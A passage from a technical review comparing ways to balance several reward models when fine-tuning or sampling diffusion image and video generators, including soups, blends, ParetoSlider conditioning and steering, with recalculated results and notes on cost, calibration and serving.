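The blend has the highest combined reward at every weight. At w = 0.8, Cheng and colleagues report a combined reward of 0.88, but the two scores give 0.8 × 1.35 − 0.2 × 0.18 = 1.04, which widens the blend's lead over the soup (0.72). At this weight, the blend's images are less attractive than the base model's, with a VILA score of −0.18 against −0.14.

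The compressibility expert scores 1.52 on its own reward and −0.40 on VILA, probably about 0.26 below the base model's VILA score. Cheng and colleagues give that base score as 0.48 in this comparison but −0.14 in their other results, so the 0.48 is probably on VILA's original scale.

They do not report the VILA expert's compressibility score, so the coin toss's score can be calculated only for VILA. It would be 0.30, 0.04 and −0.23 at the three settings, lower than the blend each time. On compressibility, the blend also scores higher than the coin toss at all three settings if the VILA expert scores below 0.27. That seems likely, since VILA rewards fine detail and the base model scores only −0.09. The blend therefore seems to find real compromises even when the rewards conflict, though the theory predicts a larger error for such pairs.

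### More rewards

At each step, the full blend needs one network evaluation per expert, while the random-adapter version needs only one in total. Cheng and colleagues tested two, three and four equally weighted rewards on the same 1,000 prompts. The table lists gains over the base model, in the order the rewards appear.

| Rewards | Gains of the full blend | Average, full blend | Average, random-adapter blend | Average, soup |
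|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, VILA | 0.54, 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| The same plus compressibility | 0.30, 0.29, 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| The same plus PickScore | 0.40, 0.22, 0.62, 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The average gain stayed steady even though the rewards interfered considerably with one another. Adding compressibility cut the ImageReward gain from 0.54 to 0.30 and the VILA gain from 0.38 to 0.29. A large gain on compressibility made up for these losses in the average, but the size of that gain depends on the reward's scale. Adding PickScore then raised the ImageReward gain to 0.40, probably because both reward models learned from human preferences and so favour similar images.

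Some interference is unavoidable, because each reward's weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 as rewards are added. Without a model trained on all three or four rewards at once, these results can't show how much of the loss the blend itself causes. A smaller test combined ImageReward, VILA and PickScore under four sets of weights, using 25 prompts and 30 images for each. Cheng and colleagues report that the blend beat the soup, CoDe and guidance on every reward, but they give these results only in a bar chart.

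### Broader prompts and a larger model

Cheng and colleagues also trained experts on all 550 GenEval prompts, which cover more than colours, and tested them on 700 new prompts of the same kind. As before, w is the weight on ImageReward, and each pair gives the ImageReward and VILA scores.

| Method | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blend | (−0.05, 0.73) | (0.13, 0.47) | (0.25, 0.18) |
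| Random-adapter blend | (−0.07, 0.69) | (0.19, 0.37) | (0.25, 0.13) |
| Coin toss (calculated) | (−0.10, 0.67) | (0.04, 0.42) | (0.17, 0.17) |
| Soup | (−0.21, 0.54) | (−0.09, 0.21) | (0.12, 0.07) |
| CoDe | (−0.07, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.01) | (0.12, −0.05) |
| Guidance | (0.02, 0.44) | (−0.35, 0.27) | (−0.41, 0.10) |

The full blend again beats the coin toss on both rewards at every setting, although its lead on VILA is tiny at w = 0.8. Guidance scores higher on ImageReward at w = 0.2, so Cheng and colleagues' claim that the blends dominate all the baselines at every setting is slightly too strong. At w = 0.5 and w = 0.8, guidance pushes ImageReward well below the base model's −0.20. The test didn't include weighted-sum fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how close the blends come to the best available front on broader prompts.

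The only test on a newer, larger model used SDXL, with the single prompt "an orange colored sandwich" for both training and testing. Training took about 72 hours on A100 graphics cards. At equal weights, the full blend scored 0.25 on ImageReward and 0.55 on VILA, compared with 0.12 and 0.56 for the coin toss and −0.10 and 0.27 for the soup. The blend is above the straight line by only about 0.03 on VILA at the same ImageReward score, and by under 0.01 at w = 0.7. The two experts conflict less here, since tuning on ImageReward alone also raised VILA from 0.01 to 0.42. A test on one prompt can confirm that blending runs on a model of this size, but it gives little evidence about quality in ordinary use. Cheng and colleagues did not test flow-matching generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX.1-dev, so their results can't be compared directly with those for repeated merging.

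### Experts that add different amounts of noise

Averaging the drifts assumes that all the experts add the same amount of noise at each step. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, remove this restriction. They treat each expert's step as a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and multiply the distributions after raising each to the power of its reward weight. The product is also Gaussian, with

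σ_w² = 1/(Σ w_i/σ_i²) and μ_w = σ_w²·Σ w_i·μ_i/σ_i²

An expert that adds less noise therefore has more influence. For example, with variances of 1 and 4 and equal reward weights, the first expert's mean gets 80% of the weight and the second's gets 20%, and the new variance is 1.6. When the variances are equal, the formula becomes the ordinary weighted average that Cheng and colleagues use. Zhang and colleagues say that the sampler is the same as that of DeRaDiff, another 2026 method, and that their own contribution is the theory behind it.

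Zhang and colleagues' method has no approximation error, as they claim, but only for the objective they chose. They replace the reward at the end of sampling with a separate objective for each step. This objective is the expected reward if the base model did all the remaining denoising, minus a KL penalty on the step itself. The best solution multiplies the base model's step probability by exp(Q/α), where Q is that expected reward. Expected rewards add up, so the weighted product of the experts' steps is exactly the best step for the combined reward. But the solution uses the exponential of an expected reward instead of the expected exponential, as Cheng and colleagues do. This moves the approximation from the sampling formula into the objective, and the resulting images still do not follow p* exactly.

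The proof also assumes that every expert is optimal for the step-by-step objective and that its steps remain Gaussian. A Gaussian multiplied by exp(Q/α) is Gaussian only if Q is at most quadratic in the noisy image. Treating Q as quadratic is a reasonable approximation for very small steps but not for large ones.

Their experiment is a second test of blending against soups, with experts trained by another group. It uses the same base model, the same two rewards and similar colour prompts, with 32 images per test prompt. The two experts have different noise variances.

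| Method | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0.22, −0.15) | (0.22, −0.15) | (0.22, −0.15) | 5.08 |
| Variance-weighted blend | (0.40, 0.52) | (0.61, 0.26) | (0.65, 0.02) | 10.14 |
| Soup | (0.24, 0.37) | (0.38, 0.04) | (0.65, −0.12) | 5.08 |

The blend beats the soup on both rewards at w = 0.2 and w = 0.5. At w = 0.8 they tie on ImageReward and the blend leads on VILA. Zhang and colleagues do not list the separate experts' scores, so the coin toss's scores can't be calculated. The soup again keeps little of its gain at equal weights, where its VILA score rises from −0.15 to only 0.04, while the blend reaches 0.26.

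Zhang and colleagues also compare their blend with CoDe and guidance, but they copied those scores from Cheng and colleagues instead of running the methods again. The copied scores don't match the published table; for example, CoDe's ImageReward at equal weights is 0.60 in one and 0.30 in the other. The copied scores probably come from an earlier version of Cheng and colleagues' paper with different test prompts, since the base model's ImageReward is 0.22 in one study and −0.22 in the other. The comparison with the soup doesn't have this problem, because Zhang and colleagues generated both sets of images themselves.

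## Training one model that takes the trade-off as an input

ParetoSlider, by Golan and colleagues, uses a single network instead of blending separate experts. The network takes the reward weights as input along with the prompt, and these weights vary during training so that it learns what to produce at every setting. A user can then change the trade-off by changing the reward weights, and sampling takes about as long as with an ordinary model.

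### Earlier forms of conditioning

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) conditioned a model on reward scores instead of reward weights. They scored every training example with every reward model, standardised each reward to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and wrote the scores into the prompt. Ordinary supervised training then taught the model which outputs go with which scores.

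At generation time, the method converts the user's weights into target scores and puts them in the prompt. With N rewards, a weight of at least 1/N sets the target to the highest score in the training data, and a smaller weight sets a proportionally lower target. For example, if two rewards each range from −2 to 2 and the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the targets are 2.0 and 2 × 0.3 × 4 − 2 = 0.4. Equal weights set both targets to the maximum, but few training examples score close to that on both rewards. The model therefore also generates new examples using targets close to the Pareto front, and a filter drops those that fall below a threshold on every reward before training resumes. Yang and colleagues report that the method takes about 10% of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning on weighted sums, for both language and diffusion models.

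Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, conditioned an image generator on a vector that identifies whose preferences to follow. For each pair of training images, their method, PPD, lowers the denoising error on the preferred image and raises it on the other, relative to a frozen copy of the base model. Training changes only the new cross-attention layers that take in the vector.

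In one experiment, Dang and colleagues used three reward models as "users", for prompt agreement (CLIP), aesthetics and human preference (HPS), and represented them by the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With the matching vector, the single model achieved 70%, 54% and 77% of the gains of three separately trained models. They then gave it mixtures it had never seen in training, such as (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Each score rose and fell with its weight, but they show this for only one prompt.

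For real users, a vision-language model computes the vector from four of a person's past choices. With GPT-4o as judge, PPD's images were preferred to the base model's in 78% of comparisons for users not seen in training. Golan and colleagues object that PPD can only interpolate between user identities it has learned. Their objection applies to the real users, but the experiment with three reward models used something close to explicit reward weights.

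Some related methods condition the model on properties of the image. *AttriCtrl* maps aesthetic attributes onto a scale from 0 to 1 and feeds the requested values to a frozen diffusion model through a small encoder.

### Learning from good and bad images

ParetoSlider builds on DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method introduced by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025). DiffusionNFT needs only finished images and their scores, whereas Flow-GRPO, used in the merging experiments, has to follow the random steps that produced each image. DiffusionNFT adds noise to a finished image, as in pre-training, and has the network predict the velocity v = ε − x₀.

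Each image gets a number ρ between 0 and 1 that says how good it is compared with other images for the same prompt, with 0.5 for an average one. Let v_θ be the prediction of the network in training and v_old that of a slowly updated copy. The loss uses two combinations of them:

v₊ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ

v₋ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ

L = ρ·‖v₊ − v‖² + (1 − ρ)·‖v₋ − v‖²

The effect is easier to see after expanding the squares. With d = v_θ − v_old for the change in the prediction and e = v − v_old for the old network's error,

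L = β²‖d‖² − 2β(2ρ − 1)·(d·e) + ‖e‖²

Training moves the prediction towards images with ρ above 0.5 and away from those with ρ below 0.5, while the first term limits the change. Zheng and colleagues report that rewards collapsed almost immediately when they trained on the positive part alone.

The constant β sets how far the loss pushes the network's prediction from the old one. Suppose a noisy image could equally well have come from a good picture with velocity 1 and ρ = 0.6, or from a bad one with velocity −1 and ρ = 0.4, and the old prediction is 0. The loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.2/β, which is 0.2 for β = 1 but 2 for β = 0.1, twice the good picture's velocity. ParetoSlider uses β = 0.1, so it relies on short rounds of training to keep the network from moving that far.

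In tests on single rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. Zheng and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on five rewards, starting with the preference and prompt-agreement rewards and then adding GenEval and OCR. The resulting model scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on OCR and 23.80 on PickScore. Flow-GRPO models that each specialised in one of these scored 0.95, 0.92 and 23.50. One network can therefore come close to several specialists at once, but this one has a single fixed balance between the rewards. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the loss to generators that predict average velocities, which are designed to sample in very few steps.

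### A round of training with random weights

Golan and colleagues change DiffusionNFT so that the reward weights vary. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw reward weights w at random for each prompt.
2. Generate a group of images from the same prompt with the same w as input.
3. Score every image with every reward model.
4. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
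5. Turn each standardised score A_m into its own ρ_m = 0.5 + 0.5·A_m/5, with A_m/5 capped at ±1.
6. Compute one DiffusionNFT loss per reward, and add the losses with weights w.
7. Add a penalty on the squared distance between the network's velocities and those of a frozen reference model, and update the network.

All images in a group share the same w. Otherwise, a photograph produced at one setting would be compared with a sketch produced at another, and the scores would partly measure the setting.

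Training draws the reward weights uniformly from all valid combinations. This almost never produces an exact (1, 0), so with a fixed probability training uses a single reward, or a mixture of only two when there are more than two. Otherwise, the model would get the least training at the extremes of the trade-off.

### Why each reward needs its own scale

Without rescaling, the reward with the widest range would dominate, as it does in weighted-sum training, and the network would learn to ignore w. In the example below, reward 1 runs from 2 to 8 and reward 2 from 0.02 to 0.08, and the user weights them 10% and 90%. "Early" means adding the raw rewards and standardising the sum, and "late" means standardising each reward before adding them, as ParetoSlider does.

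| Image | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Raw weighted sum | ρ, early | Standardised scores | ρ, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.06 | 0.254 | 0.36 | (−1.34, 0.45) | 0.53 |
| B | 4 | 0.08 | 0.472 | 0.46 | (−0.45, 1.34) | 0.62 |
| C | 6 | 0.04 | 0.636 | 0.54 | (0.45, −0.45) | 0.46 |
| D | 8 | 0.02 | 0.818 | 0.63 | (1.34, −1.34) | 0.39 |

Training on the raw sum pulls the network towards D, the worst image on the reward the user cares about most, whereas separate standardisation pulls it towards B, the best image on that reward.

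This method, which Golan and colleagues call late scalarisation, is equivalent to training on a weighted sum of standardised rewards. All the losses share the same v₊ and v₋, each is linear in its ρ_m, and the weights sum to one, so adding them gives exactly one DiffusionNFT loss with ρ = Σ w_m ρ_m. The cap makes no difference, because in a group of 24 images no standardised score can exceed 4.8. They stress that w enters only when the losses are added, but this matters less than they suggest. Any advantage over summing the raw rewards comes from standardising them.

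Opposed rewards then partly cancel. In the example, the weighted scores have a standard deviation of 1 when one reward has all the weight but only 0.32 at equal weights, so the training signal is about a third as strong there. The reward-tilted target p* behaves the same way. Standardising the sum afterwards, as early scalarisation does, would restore the signal to full strength at equal weights.

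The settings also imply a rough KL strength. If training ran until the rewards and the distance penalty balanced, the Stable Diffusion model would resemble a reward-tilted target with α of about 0.5, measured in standard deviations of the reward. The video model's penalty is ten times larger, which gives an α of about 5. Training on Stable Diffusion lasted nine epochs, so it may have stopped well before reaching that balance.

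After standardisation, a reward whose small differences are mostly noise has as much influence as one that clearly separates good images from bad. The divisor also changes with the prompt and as the model improves, so equal weights don't set a fixed trade-off between the raw rewards.

### How the weights enter the network

The generators are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches through a stack of similar blocks. Each block scales, shifts and gates its activations according to the current noise level. ParetoSlider adds the reward weights as another input to these adjustments.

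In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a small network turns w into a vector and adds it to the noise-level vector, which reaches every block. Another small network produces a single correction, which each block multiplies by its own gate and adds to the image activations. Both networks start with outputs close to zero, so the generator initially behaves as it did before. Training changes only these networks and a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

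FluxKontext, an image editor, receives its instructions mainly through the text side of the network, so the weights alter the scales and shifts of the text activations. LTX-2, a video generator with 19 billion parameters, uses the gated correction on the video side.

An ablation on Stable Diffusion compared this design with three others. Giving each block its own correction worked about as well as sharing one. The other two designs, one placing w in extra tokens before the prompt and the other a hybrid that changed the blocks' scales and shifts, gave weaker control and drifted towards one reward. Like the extra tokens, RaTE's learned words gave only coarse control.

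### Photographs against sketches

In their main test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Golan and colleagues traded photorealism against the look of a hand-drawn sketch. For photorealism, they trained with PickScore and a prompt for a camera snapshot. The sketch reward combines a style classifier with statistics about edges and plain backgrounds. They tested with different scorers, using CLIPScore for photorealism and a rating by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL for sketches.

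Golan and colleagues compared ParetoSlider with three alternatives. The first is weighted-sum fine-tuning with DiffusionNFT, which trains a separate model for each of five settings. The second is prompt rewriting, in which a language model rephrases the request as a photograph, a sketch or an equal mix. The third is *Flow-Multi* (2026), which, like Parrot, drops dominated images and updates the model on the rest. It also masks the contribution of low-reward images. A pure photograph and a pure sketch can both be non-dominated, so this selection gives the model little direction when two styles conflict. Their project page shows Flow-Multi's output after 100, 200 and 300 epochs, and at each point the user gets one fixed result.

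The table shows hypervolumes for this test and the editing test described below, each based on 100 prompts. "Kept" is the number of settings that no other setting of the same method seems to dominate.

| Method | Photo or sketch | Kept | Editing | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoSlider | 0.870 | 5 of 5 | 0.574 | 5 of 5 |
| Prompt rewriting | 0.827 | 2 of 3 | 0.459 | 3 of 3 |
| Flow-Multi | 0.683 | 1 of 1 | – | – |
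| Separate fixed-weight models | 0.435 | 2 of 5 | 0.516 | 4 of 5 |
| Text-guidance sweep | – | – | 0.561 | 3 of 4 |
| Image-guidance sweep | – | – | 0.395 | 1 of 4 |

Golan and colleagues rescaled each score so that the worst result from any method is 0 and the best is 1, then measured hypervolume from (0, 0). The hypervolumes therefore depend on which methods were included, and the two columns cannot be compared.

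ParetoSlider has the highest hypervolume, but its lead over prompt rewriting is small, and rewriting needs no training. Part of the lead may come from testing ParetoSlider at five settings and rewriting at three, since adding settings can raise a hypervolume but never lower it. ParetoSlider clearly adds control, because all five of its settings are useful and a user can choose any point between them.

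The measured conflict is also milder than the task suggests. Flow-Multi's one model covers 0.683 of the square by itself, so it must score at least 0.683 on both rescaled rewards. Choosing at random between two perfect specialists, each scoring zero on the other's reward, would cover only 0.5. CLIPScore probably explains part of this, because a good sketch can match the prompt as well as a photograph. Training also began from a checkpoint already tuned on PickScore and CLIPScore.

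It is unclear why the fixed-weight models did so poorly. Five separate networks, each trained for as many epochs as ParetoSlider, did worse than Flow-Multi's single network. Golan and colleagues say that these models collapse towards the dominant reward, which the difference in reward scales could explain. But in another ablation, a conditioned model trained with early scalarisation reached a front similar to the default's, as did one trained with a smooth Tchebycheff loss, which emphasises whichever reward lags furthest behind. Late scalarisation mainly made the steps between settings more even, while the alternatives drifted towards photorealism at intermediate weights. Scale alone therefore does not seem to explain the failure. A fixed-weight baseline with separately standardised rewards would have shown how much conditioning itself contributes.

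### Image editing and video

For FluxKontext, the two rewards are how well the result follows an editing instruction, scored by Qwen2.5-VL, and how similar it stays to the source image, scored by CLIP. The training set consists of instructions for editing portraits, such as changing the hair to silver. A model can maximise similarity by returning the picture unchanged, so the intermediate settings of the trade-off matter most.

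Users of image editors can already control this trade-off through classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without a condition and exaggerates the difference. Users can set its strength separately for the text and the source image. Golan and colleagues swept both strengths and scored all methods with VIEScore, which prompts GPT-4o to rate the success of an edit and the degree of overediting.

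ParetoSlider's hypervolume of 0.574 is only slightly above the 0.561 of the text-guidance sweep, which had one setting fewer. Without repeated runs or error bars, that gap could be noise. Golan and colleagues report that strong text guidance over-saturates the colours, that strong image guidance adds artifacts, and that text guidance covers less of the range. The fixed-weight models scored 0.516 here, much better than on sketches.

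On LTX-2, the slider moves between camera footage and 3D animation. Both rewards come from one vision-language model, which rates eight frames of each clip under two sets of instructions. The results are example frames that illustrate the change in style, with no scores, so they show only that the method runs on a large video model. The results for mixtures of three styles on Stable Diffusion are also only pictures.

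Each slider's effect depends on the rewards used. When Golan and colleagues swapped one sketch reward for another, with the same prompt and weights, the sketches looked different. They warn that if a sketch reward responds to grey images, the model would optimise the wrong thing. Their tests include no human ratings or measure of diversity.

### No test against soups or blends

No experiment compares ParetoSlider with a rewarded soup or with Diffusion Blend on any of the three generators. Golan and colleagues cite both and criticise them for storing one checkpoint per reward, but LoRA adapters are small, and a soup samples about as fast as ParetoSlider. The case for conditioning over soups therefore depends on whether conditioning produces a better Pareto front, which has not been measured for images. The results also lack a straight-line baseline, although the two ends of the slider could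 have served as its experts.

The nearest evidence comes from text, where Yang and colleagues found that their conditioned model reached a better front than soups or reinforcement learning on weighted sums of rewards in assistant and summarisation tasks. A direct test on images would take little extra work. If the five fixed-weight models include the two trained on a single reward, averaging the adapters of those two would give a soup with the same base model, prompts and training length.

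## Changing the trade-off or adding a reward after training

With ParetoSlider, changing the reward weights only changes an input to the network, but adding a reward requires retraining the network. Adding a reward is easier with soups, blends and steering. Changing the weights or adding a reward is hardest with weighted-sum fine-tuning, because each setting needs a separate model.

### How the number of runs grows

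With weights in steps of 0.1, a setting divides ten tenths among m rewards. Each division corresponds to a row of ten marks with m − 1 dividers among them, so the number of settings is the number of ways to place the dividers:

C(m + 9, m − 1)

This gives 11 settings for two rewards, 66 for three, 286 for four and 1,001 for five. A finer step makes the grid grow faster. For example, steps of 0.05 give 231 settings for three rewards.

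Adding a reward to an existing grid doesn't require repeating the old runs, because they are the settings that give the new reward no weight. Going from two rewards to three therefore takes 55 new runs, and going from three to four takes 220. Replacing a reward model invalidates every run that gave it any weight, which is 10 of 11 runs with two rewards, 55 of 66 with three and 220 of 286 with four.

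A developer can train fewer models and give each user the one whose reward weights are closest to their preference. Rame and colleagues calculated the average reward for users whose preferences are spread evenly between two rewards, and found that weighted-sum training needed many more than two runs to match a soup made from two experts. This result depends on the soup performing well. When Cheng and colleagues tested ImageReward and VILA, the soup scored worse than picking one of its two experts at random. In that test, three weighted-sum models (the two experts and one trained on both rewards weighted equally) would serve the average user better than the five published soup settings.

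A model conditioned on the reward weights does not require training a separate model for each weighting. On Stable Diffusion, Golan and colleagues trained one such model, ParetoSlider, for nine epochs, and their five fixed-weight models for 45 epochs in total.

### The costs side by side

In this table, m is the number of rewards and T is the number of denoising steps. The steering rows use the settings from the experiments described earlier.

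| Route | Training runs | Stored adapters | Network evaluations per image | Calls to each reward model per image | Training for a new or replaced reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum fine-tuning | 11, 66 or 286 for m = 2, 3 or 4 | One per run | T | 0 | Every setting that gives it weight |
| Rewarded soup | m | m | T | 0 | One expert |
| Full blend | m | m | m × T | 0 | One expert |
| Random-adapter blend | m | m | T | 0 | One expert |
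| Repeated merging, K rounds | m × K | m, plus the merged model | T | 0 | Up to all m × K runs |
| Conditioned model | 1 | 1, plus small conditioning networks | T | 0 | The whole run |
| Feynman-Kac steering, 4 particles, 100 steps | 0 | 0 | 400 | 20 | None |
| DAS, 16 particles, 100 steps | 0 | 0 | About 1,600, each with a backward pass | About 1,600 | None |

Classifier-free guidance doubles the number of network evaluations. ParetoSlider did not need it on Stable Diffusion because its training started from a checkpoint that already produced good images at a guidance scale of 1.

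Run counts are only a rough guide to compute, and few papers give running times. Cheng and colleagues needed 72 hours on SDXL for a single prompt, and the preparation time Ba and colleagues report implies roughly 17 hours of training for their optimal-transport method. Chen and colleagues report using 32 A100s and the number of steps, but not the running time. With batches of 576 images, their first GenEval expert processed about 2.4 million images and their first OCR expert about 0.9 million. The choice of algorithm can make an even larger difference, as DiffusionNFT's speed advantage over Flow-GRPO shows.

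Users may also want to change the KL strength. For weighted-sum training this multiplies the grid, so five strengths and three rewards would take 330 runs. Steering takes α as a sampling setting, and a soup can scale its averaged adapter up or down. For blends, combining the two formulas of Cheng and colleagues gives

f ≈ (1 − λ)·f_base + λ·Σ w_i f_i

where λ sets the strength and w the balance. The base model adds one more network evaluation per step, for m + 1 in total. They tested the two controls separately but not together.

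### Adding or replacing a reward

Training a new expert leaves the old ones unchanged, but averaging it into a soup dilutes their effects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Chen and colleagues' equal-weight soup of the PickScore and OCR experts kept 48% of the PickScore expert's gain over the base model and 78% of the OCR expert's. Adding the GenEval expert at equal weight reduced these to 31% and 61%. Adding a reward this way therefore changes every existing user's trade-off, even if their settings stay the same.

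Adding experts can still help despite the dilution. Rame and colleagues averaged the weights of up to five image-captioning experts, each trained on a different text-overlap metric. Each added expert widened the range of metrics on which the averaged model did well. An equal average of all five beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting model had been trained on.

When a better reward model replaces an old one, the developer can first score the existing soups with the new model, since choosing λ on validation samples works for any reward. In captioning, Rame and colleagues interpolated between experts trained on the metrics BLEU1 and ROUGE, then scored the soups on BLEU2, which neither expert had trained on. The best soups were close to the BLEU1 expert, as expected given how similar BLEU1 and BLEU2 are. If no existing soup scores well enough, the developer needs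 a new expert.

Golan and colleagues warn that one badly specified reward can distort the whole trade-off surface, so a mistake in the sketch reward may also affect settings that mostly favour photorealism. A model conditioned on the reward weights has no separate expert to replace, so correcting the mistake means repeating the run for all the rewards. Adding a third reward also lengthens the weight vector, which changes the input size of the conditioning networks. Starting the new run from the old model might save time, but Golan and colleagues report no test of this.

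After repeated merging, removing a reward is as hard as changing an early coefficient. Adding one may be easier, because the developer could start another round from the merged model with an extra expert. However, Chen and colleagues' five-reward model seems to have used all five rewards from the first round.

Steering can use a new reward model as soon as the developer has set its scale. If the provider then updates that model, all later steered images are affected without any decision by the developer, whereas a fine-tuned generator keeps its behaviour.

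### What a slider setting delivers

A weight of 0.2 on a reward does not deliver 20% of that reward. Suppose the Pareto front is a quarter circle on which each reward runs from 0 to 1. The point that maximises w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is

(r₁, r₂) = (w₁, w₂) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 then give rewards of 0.24 and 0.97. If a new version of the first reward model doubled all its scores, the same weights would select images with 45% of the maximum on the first reward and 89% on the second. To get the old images back, the developer would have to lower the first weight from 0.2 to 0.11.

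The effect of a given weight also depends on the method. In Cheng and colleagues' test with ImageReward and VILA, weighted-sum fine-tuning, the full blend and the soup all range between the same two experts. With a weight of 0.2 on ImageReward, the weighted-sum model covered 72% of the distance between the two experts' ImageReward scores, the full blend covered 40%, and the soup covered none. A slider calibrated for one method will therefore be inaccurate for another.

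We can draw such a calibration curve from the merging results of Chen and colleagues. The table covers one-shot soups of the PickScore and OCR experts. For each reward, it gives the soup's score as a percentage of the way from the other expert's score (0%) to the score of the expert trained on that reward (100%).

| Coefficient on the OCR expert | OCR, SD 3.5 M | PickScore, SD 3.5 M | OCR, FLUX | PickScore, FLUX |
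|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 92% | 25% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 71% | 54% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 47% | 78% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 86% | 26% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 8% | 100% | 8% |

Equal coefficients favour text on both generators. A coefficient of about 0.4 on the OCR expert gives balanced scores of 61% and 59% on Stable Diffusion and 68% and 66% on FLUX. A developer could put that setting at the middle of the slider and rescale the rest to match.

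Part of a slider's range can also be useless. On FLUX after three merges, an equal mix of the GenEval and PickScore adapters scores 0.93 on GenEval, the same as the GenEval adapter alone. Raising the GenEval coefficient from 0.5 to 1 only lowers PickScore, from 23.091 to 22.115, so a calibrated slider would stop at 0.5.

Calibration requires no training, but it requires many images. Chen and colleagues scored 2,048 test cases for PickScore and 1,018 for OCR, so a curve with 11 settings requires scoring about 34,000 cases. The developer has to measure the curve again after replacing an expert and after each further merge. For steering, every point on the curve also requires a full search.

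### Why one curve does not fit every prompt

A calibration curve averages over prompts, and individual prompts can fall far from it. GenEval groups its prompts by skill, and Chen and colleagues' scores show that an equal soup of three experts keeps more of the GenEval expert's gain on some skills than on others.

| Type of prompt | Base model | GenEval expert | Equal soup | Share of the gain kept |
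|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 80% |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 55% |
| Colour of each object | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 45% |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 29% |

These scores are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On FLUX, the soup kept 69% of the gain for two objects, 53% for counting and 18% for position, so the pattern is probably not due to chance. Someone who asks for a dog to the left of a bicycle needs a much higher GenEval coefficient than someone who only wants both in the picture.

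A prompt's wording can also conflict with the slider setting. One of the prompts Golan and colleagues show in their photograph-or-sketch test asks for a charcoal sketch of a city skyline. The prompt agrees with the reward at the sketch end of the slider, but the model has to override it at the photographic end. The same weights will probably produce different-looking images for this prompt than for one that names no style.

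Developers could measure separate curves for a few kinds of prompt, such as portraits, posters with text and scenes with several objects. *RewardFlow* (2026), a method that steers image editing with reward gradients, splits the prompt into parts ("semantic primitives") and calculates the weights at each step from these parts, the current reward scores and the noise level. These automatic weights suit the prompt but no longer reflect a balance that the user chose, so a user who wants control would need a further setting.

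### Serving users with different weights

A server usually saves time by processing several requests in one batch, which is simple only if all the requests use the same network. Weighted-sum fine-tuning makes batching hard because each setting has its own adapter. A soup has the same problem if the server merges the averaged adapters into the base weights, because each setting then needs its own full copy of the network.

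The server can instead keep the adapters separate and apply the coefficients inside each layer:

output = W·x + Σ λ_i·B_i(A_i·x)

Running the adapters separately and averaging their outputs with weights λ gives exactly the same result as merging the averaged products B_iA_i, but λ can differ between images in the same batch. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the base layer needs a million multiplications and an adapter of rank 32, the size Chen and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion, needs 64,000. Three adapters therefore add about 19% to the layer's computation. Merging still makes sense when many users share the same λ.

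A full blend is easy to batch because it uses the same experts whatever weights the user chooses. With eight users and two experts, the server runs all eight noisy images through each expert, then averages the two predictions for each image using its user's weights.

With the random-adapter blend, users in one batch may draw different experts at the same step. The server can make this less frequent by drawing one random number per step for the whole batch and using the first expert for every user whose weight on it exceeds that number. Two users with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 on the first expert would then need different experts in only 40% of the steps. Each user's images keep the right distribution, but images in the same batch are no longer independent.

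Models conditioned on the reward weights are the simplest to serve. Each request includes its own reward weights, so an ordinary batch can mix requests with different trade-offs. The server keeps one set of model parameters in memory and doesn't need the reward models after training and calibration.

Steering has to run the reward models for every image. Gradient guidance usually keeps them in memory beside the generator and the decoder. Methods that use only scores can run the reward models on other machines, but sampling has to wait for the scores at each selection step. A small aesthetic predictor adds little computation. Golan and colleagues, however, used a vision-language model with about seven billion parameters as the reward for their video styles. A steering method would have to run such a model many times for each clip. Batching requests also helps less, because each request's particles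 already take up several places in the batch.
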